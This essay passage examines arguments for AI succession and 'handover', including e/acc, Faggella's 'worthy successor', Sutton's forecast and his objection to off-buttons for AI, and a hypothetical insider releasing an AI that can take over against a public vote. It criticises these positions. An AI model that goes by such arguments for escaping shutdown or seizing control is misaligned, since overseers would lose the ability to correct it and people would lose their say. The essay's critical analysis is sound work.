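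**Dispersed power** means no single group can impose its mistakes on everyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and AI companies to check their systems for secret loyalties and share their capabilities with outside bodies. MacAskill suggests that American allies could take a larger part in making advanced chips, so that one country couldn't dominate the rest.

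However, rival projects may race each other. If ten independent projects each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%. A single project with a comfortable lead could slow down, but it might also become powerful enough to rule everyone. MacAskill therefore prefers a lead that several parties share, such as companies within one country or a coalition of democracies.

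He also argues that the leading country should be willing to share the gains, because 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it. That is true for most people, who would hardly notice the missing fifth. A strict total utilitarian would value the two equally, so the safeguard is weakest against people who want to use every resource to produce as much well-being as possible.

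Bentham's Bulldog suggests a different way to disperse power, which is to require the leading AI models from different companies to agree before any handoff. If five systems each had a 20% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But the systems learn from much the same human writing, and if they had all picked up the same error, the figure could be close to 20%. Requiring unanimity would also let one badly trained system block a good plan.

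**Slowing down** gives all the other safeguards time to work. MacAskill thinks that the leaders of both the United States and China would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because it would threaten their positions. Each would be tempted to cheat, but would probably notice if the other did, and could respond. Slowing down would also make people wait longer for medicines and other benefits. If only the more responsible countries slowed down, the less responsible ones might get ahead.

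**Broad consent** also takes time, and it can let people who are wrong block people who are right. If a plan needs the support of 90% of the population, just over 10% can stop it. Consent among humans also leaves out animals and digital minds, so a proposal to exploit either might pass easily. But the requirement would stop any of the five overconfident groups from acting until it had convinced people who didn't already share its values. The thirty thousand would have to make their case to everyone who had failed their tests, and accept a refusal.

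## From 2023: Support for AI succession among people who build AI

Whether anyone asks for that consent may depend on the people who build AI, and some of them think that machines should replace humanity or that nobody can prevent it. In an early example, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites a book by the physicist Max Tegmark for this account. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that Page also accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

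The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* attributes to Page the further prediction that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources "and the best would win". Karl Pearson said much the same about races, and winning a struggle for resources is no better evidence of merit among kinds of intelligence than among races. These accounts of Page's views come from other people, so they may leave out qualifications he made.

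### Sutton's forecast

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that year, he argued that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can decide for the whole of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
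2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. He thinks all four steps are "sure to happen", and Patel agreed with them. But if each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%.

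The fourth step is plausible as a comparison between species, since humans have far more power than chimpanzees, but the best reasoners rarely rule human societies. The first step doesn't show that countries can't hold a technology back. There is no world government, yet 75 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and such births have remained extremely rare. AI is much more profitable, so countries may find it harder to restrain. Even so, delaying it by a few decades would matter a great deal to people alive today. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton had put the chance of something resembling AGI by 2040 at only one in two.

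Predicting that AI will succeed us does not justify it, just as most people know they will die and still see a doctor. But Sutton also thinks we should be proud of AI succession. He describes a universe that produced stars, planets and life, and is now producing designed beings. He says living things copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas we will understand the minds we design. Patel worried about giving power to "entities we don't fully understand", which fairly describes current AI systems, since developers have to study them after training to find out what they have learned. Sutton also asks us to take the point of view of the universe, but Williams denied that the universe has a point of view.

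In a 2023 talk in Toronto, Sutton said that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that some should be more like citizens than tools. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes the discussion that followed, in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans exterminated the dodo and the great auk without malice toward either.

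Sutton is calm about the worst case too. He was asked, in a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". But people can object to being killed without thinking their DNA is sacred. He also compared AI systems to children, and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents have no such button, but laws restrain their children as adults, and no child can displace everyone else.

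He told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If succession is inevitable, it will happen even to people who refuse it. And if nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf.

### The "will of the universe"

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, roughly as follows:

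1. Physics makes some futures much more probable than others, namely those in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
2. Life does this, and intelligence helps life to do it on a larger scale.
3. Markets are a form of intelligence too, and work better without central control.
4. We should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of intelligence, whatever it is made of.

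Verdon has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. He welcomes this because he values the growth of intelligence and civilisation, and well-being plays little part in his reasoning.

The argument begins with the physics of turning energy into entropy but ends with the aim of turning energy into "utility". If entropy were what mattered, the Sun would be far more successful than civilisation, since it gives off about twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. Aiming for utility instead requires deciding whose utility counts, which can't be settled by physics. One reader of the essay imagined a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients should return to the soil.

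The essay also praises variation, because a population with more variation in fitness adapts faster. That seems to be a reason to keep humans as well as machines. It responds to the worry about unconscious successors by claiming that conscious ones would outcompete them. But bacteria have thrived for billions of years, and few people think they feel anything.

### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, says the aim of advanced AI should be to produce a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. In 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. About 100 people came, according to a *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella had told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition",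 not about AI that serves forever as a tool.

A second meeting followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

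Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. This comes closer to an argument from well-being than anything in Verdon or Sutton. But one torch can light another without going out, so the comparison only supports creating more conscious beings. Faggella would need a further reason for letting humans disappear, such as a shortage of resources.

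Faggella also needs the successors to be conscious. In the title of his podcast episode with the astronomer Martin Rees, he writes that if they're conscious, we should step aside. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella introduces the episode as an interview about humanity as a stepping stone to designed intelligence. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he would accept AI successors more willingly if they were clearly distinct individuals, and that he also cares whether they would have art and curiosity.

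Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Faggella could correctly answer that conscious successors' lives would be valuable to the successors. But then neither side could appeal to a ranking of lives that does not depend on who values them, and valuing their own lives would not entitle the successors to take ours.

At drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he didn't mind if humans died out. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they have learned from human writing. But libraries also preserve human writing, and most people wouldn't say that humanity had survived if only its libraries remained.

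### How common is the view?

The most specific figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he estimates that about 10% of people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they believe AI will be morally superior to us and will improve the universe. He thinks about another 5% accept it because they believe AI will be fitter to survive. The essay doesn't explain how he arrived at these estimates.

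Other observers give conflicting impressions. Samuel says that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that few people hold it but that they have great influence. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery worries that a large fraction of the AI safety community would choose a good enough AI over human descendants. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says that after three weeks of living in San Francisco she had overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed, though she doubted that this was a common position. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a June 2026 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, mentions the hope of building a worthy successor as one of several motives among AI developers.

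The symposia can't show how common support for succession is among people who build AI. If 50,000 people worked on AI and only 1% favoured succession, that would still be 500 supporters, enough to fill the San Francisco mansion five times. Guests also don't have to agree with their host, as Carson showed.

Surveys of AI researchers have usually asked how likely human extinction is, so their results don't show whether researchers would welcome it. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. One version of its question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. AI Frontiers says that the vast majority of the public rejects the utilitarian worldview, but it gives no polling figures. Most people surely don't want to be exterminated, but fewer might object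 to a slow change that their great-grandchildren chose for themselves, so a useful survey would have to ask about the two separately.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) offers a reason to expect some support among people who build AI. They believe that their work might be catastrophic, but they also want to think well of themselves. They can resolve this conflict by believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir, which would make them heroes and guarantee a good future. According to the essay, this is less common than believing that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AGI first. Having a motive to believe in AI succession doesn't make the belief false, and humans also have an obvious motive for believing that they are irreplaceable.

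### Blaming the utilitarians

*Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) argues that utilitarians in AI companies are more dangerous than accelerationists because they are more numerous and sound kinder. It criticizes people who accept the total view and so have reason to give everything to AI systems that are much happier than we are. They could be a threat without wanting human extinction, because they might accept a risk of it.

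The essay imagines that the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian employee thinks this throws away most of the value the future could have, and releases an AI that can take over. As an invented example, suppose that human control is certain to produce a future worth 1, while releasing the AI produces a future worth 1,000 if it works and 0 if it fails. The total view favours releasing the AI if the chance of success is above 0.1%, so the employee should release it even if there is a 99.8% chance that it fails and everyone dies.

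A utilitarian could reply that the numbers undervalue human control, because people who keep control can still create happy digital minds later. If there were even a 10% chance that they would, human control would be worth about 100 instead of 1, and releasing the AI would be reckless. This is a good reply as long as that chance remains, but it would not help if the vote permanently banned digital minds.

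The essay treats too briefly some views that several of the people it criticises had already published. Shulman and Bostrom suggested leaving humans 0.01% of all resources, and AI Frontiers takes this as proof that the two would choose the AIs if they had to. But they proposed the compromise partly because nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, and this uncertainty is a reason to respect theories that forbid killing. Davidson did write that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover but, as the essay acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not democracy.

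The evidence about the companies is also thin. AI Frontiers points to two marriages, one now over, and a shared house that connect leading figures at Anthropic with founders of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and its main organisations. One of those founders, MacAskill, has argued for sharing power widely and has developed a theory to avoid filling the universe with identical happy minds. Critch's 10% doesn't measure how many people are utilitarians either. Someone may think, as Dietrich did, that AI will be morally superior because it will be more honest or less cruel, without caring about total well-being.

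AI Frontiers proposes that the American government block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" once AI can do most AI research by itself. Officials would have to examine employees' moral opinions. They would also gain a say over which values AI systems may have, which would be very useful to a group that wanted to make its own values permanent. Forbidding the act would be safer than forbidding the philosophy. A rule against releasing an AI to overturn a vote would apply equally to utilitarians, accelerationists and would-be dictators.

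The essay recommends replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, which it says doesn't recommend replacing humans. But on Hendrycks's formula, newcomers who were happy enough could still outweigh us. The researcher at the New York drinks is an example of how Eigenism might go wrong. He was reassured about human extinction because AI systems carry part of the human pattern, which Eigenism counts as a reason to care about them.

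### Merging with machines

In October 2026, *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argued that the label draws attention to people who want to be succeeded by separate machines, which would displace us "like an invasive species". Torres thinks many more people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over but hope to become those posthumans themselves. They may reject AI successionism and still expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear.

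Torres's main example is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In a 2017 blog post that The Nation quotes, Altman wrote that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then lets the operating system take over.) He has said he would love to have his brain uploaded, and has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for this purpose. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and not entities to replace them, which is compatible with his earlier statements if an uploaded person is still a person.

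It isn't clear that humans would survive merging with machines. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain without harming her and starts a digital copy. She can talk to the copy, and it will keep running after she dies. When she does die, most people would say that she is gone and has left a remarkable heir. She would have been no better off if the scan had destroyed her brain. Replacing her neurons one at a time over many years might preserve her better, because there would never be two of her. So whether humans would survive merging, or be replaced and mistake that for survival, depends on how the merging works and on what makes someone the same person.

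Torres also argues that posthumans and ordinary humans couldn't coexist for long, because humans would be useless and would use up resources posthumans wanted. This is a real danger, but uselessness alone doesn't lead to extinction. Retired people do little paid work and use plenty of resources, but their votes, savings and relatives protect them. Ordinary humans would need similar protections, and Torres has good reason to doubt they would keep them.

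Torres's list of examples is less convincing. It includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, because he wrote that AI might make it possible to radically modify human biology and upload minds. But someone can expect or even welcome these technologies without wanting everyone who declines them to disappear. Torres also concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that humans should die out.

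Even if merging worked, somebody would have to decide who could do it. A biologist at the New York drinks wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group would make the transition. The Nation asks who would own the computers running the uploaded minds, and takes it as obvious that billionaires would exclude everyone else. They might not, since new technologies often become cheap. But if merging cost $100,000 a person, merging everyone would cost $800 trillion, about seven years of global output, so the rich would have the choice long before anyone else.

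Refusing to merge might also be difficult. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has said that people who don't upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". This may only be a prediction, but if it is right, people can't refuse to upgrade without losing their place in society. A person who merges for that reason has not consented in the way Sutton says he wants.

### The comparison with eugenics

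Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2024 that the hope of creating superior beings through AI descends from twentieth-century eugenics. One direct connection is Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Torres also objects to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Torres, Yudkowsky compared keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child.

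An idea's origins don't show that it is wrong. Statisticians still use methods that Galton and Pearson developed, without accepting their views on race. Defenders of succession can also point out that Galton ranked groups of people and expected his own to rank well, whereas someone who thinks machines should replace all humans equally favours no human group.

This defence works better for Sutton than for the biologist. If some people are to merge and others are not, somebody has to sort them, whether by wealth, intelligence or willingness. The people doing the sorting would probably include themselves among those who merge. That comes close to Bernal's forecast that altered scientists would leave most people behind. The sorting would resemble the old eugenics even more if the people left behind were also discouraged from having children.

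### Handing over without dying out

In November 2026 Teslo shifted the argument from survival to control. An employee of one of the big AI companies had told her that the only future he could see after superintelligence arrived was one where humanity was permanently disempowered under a god he hoped would be kind. He said he didn't prefer this outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. She found that many people in San Francisco considered something similar one of the better outcomes. She calls this view "handoverism" and thinks it is much more common there than the wish for humans to die out.

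Teslo asks when most of humanity would get to agree to such an arrangement, and what democracy would mean once it was in place. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another if machines did all the work. A handoverist could reply that friends and grandparents are useful without being paid. That is true, but it doesn't answer her point about democracy, because people can be useful to their friends and still have no say in how their country is run.

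Teslo discusses an essay in which Alexander defends handover and describes several forms it could take. As she reads him, he favours building a godlike AI, making sure it is fully aligned, and then asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be sure enough of the AI's benevolence. In this version of handover, people would also have no sure way to remove it from power.

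The employee told Teslo that superintelligence was something "which we cannot stop at this point", while working for a company that was building it. He may be right that his own resignation would change nothing. The same could be true of each employee at every other AI company, even if the companies could stop by acting together. That is a reason to seek an agreement between the companies, as countries do with fishing quotas, before treating the outcome as settled.

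Alexander would require that we first determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned. If "our" refers to humanity, the handover would need something like a worldwide vote, and might never happen. If it refers to the staff of one company, everyone else would hear about the decision afterwards.
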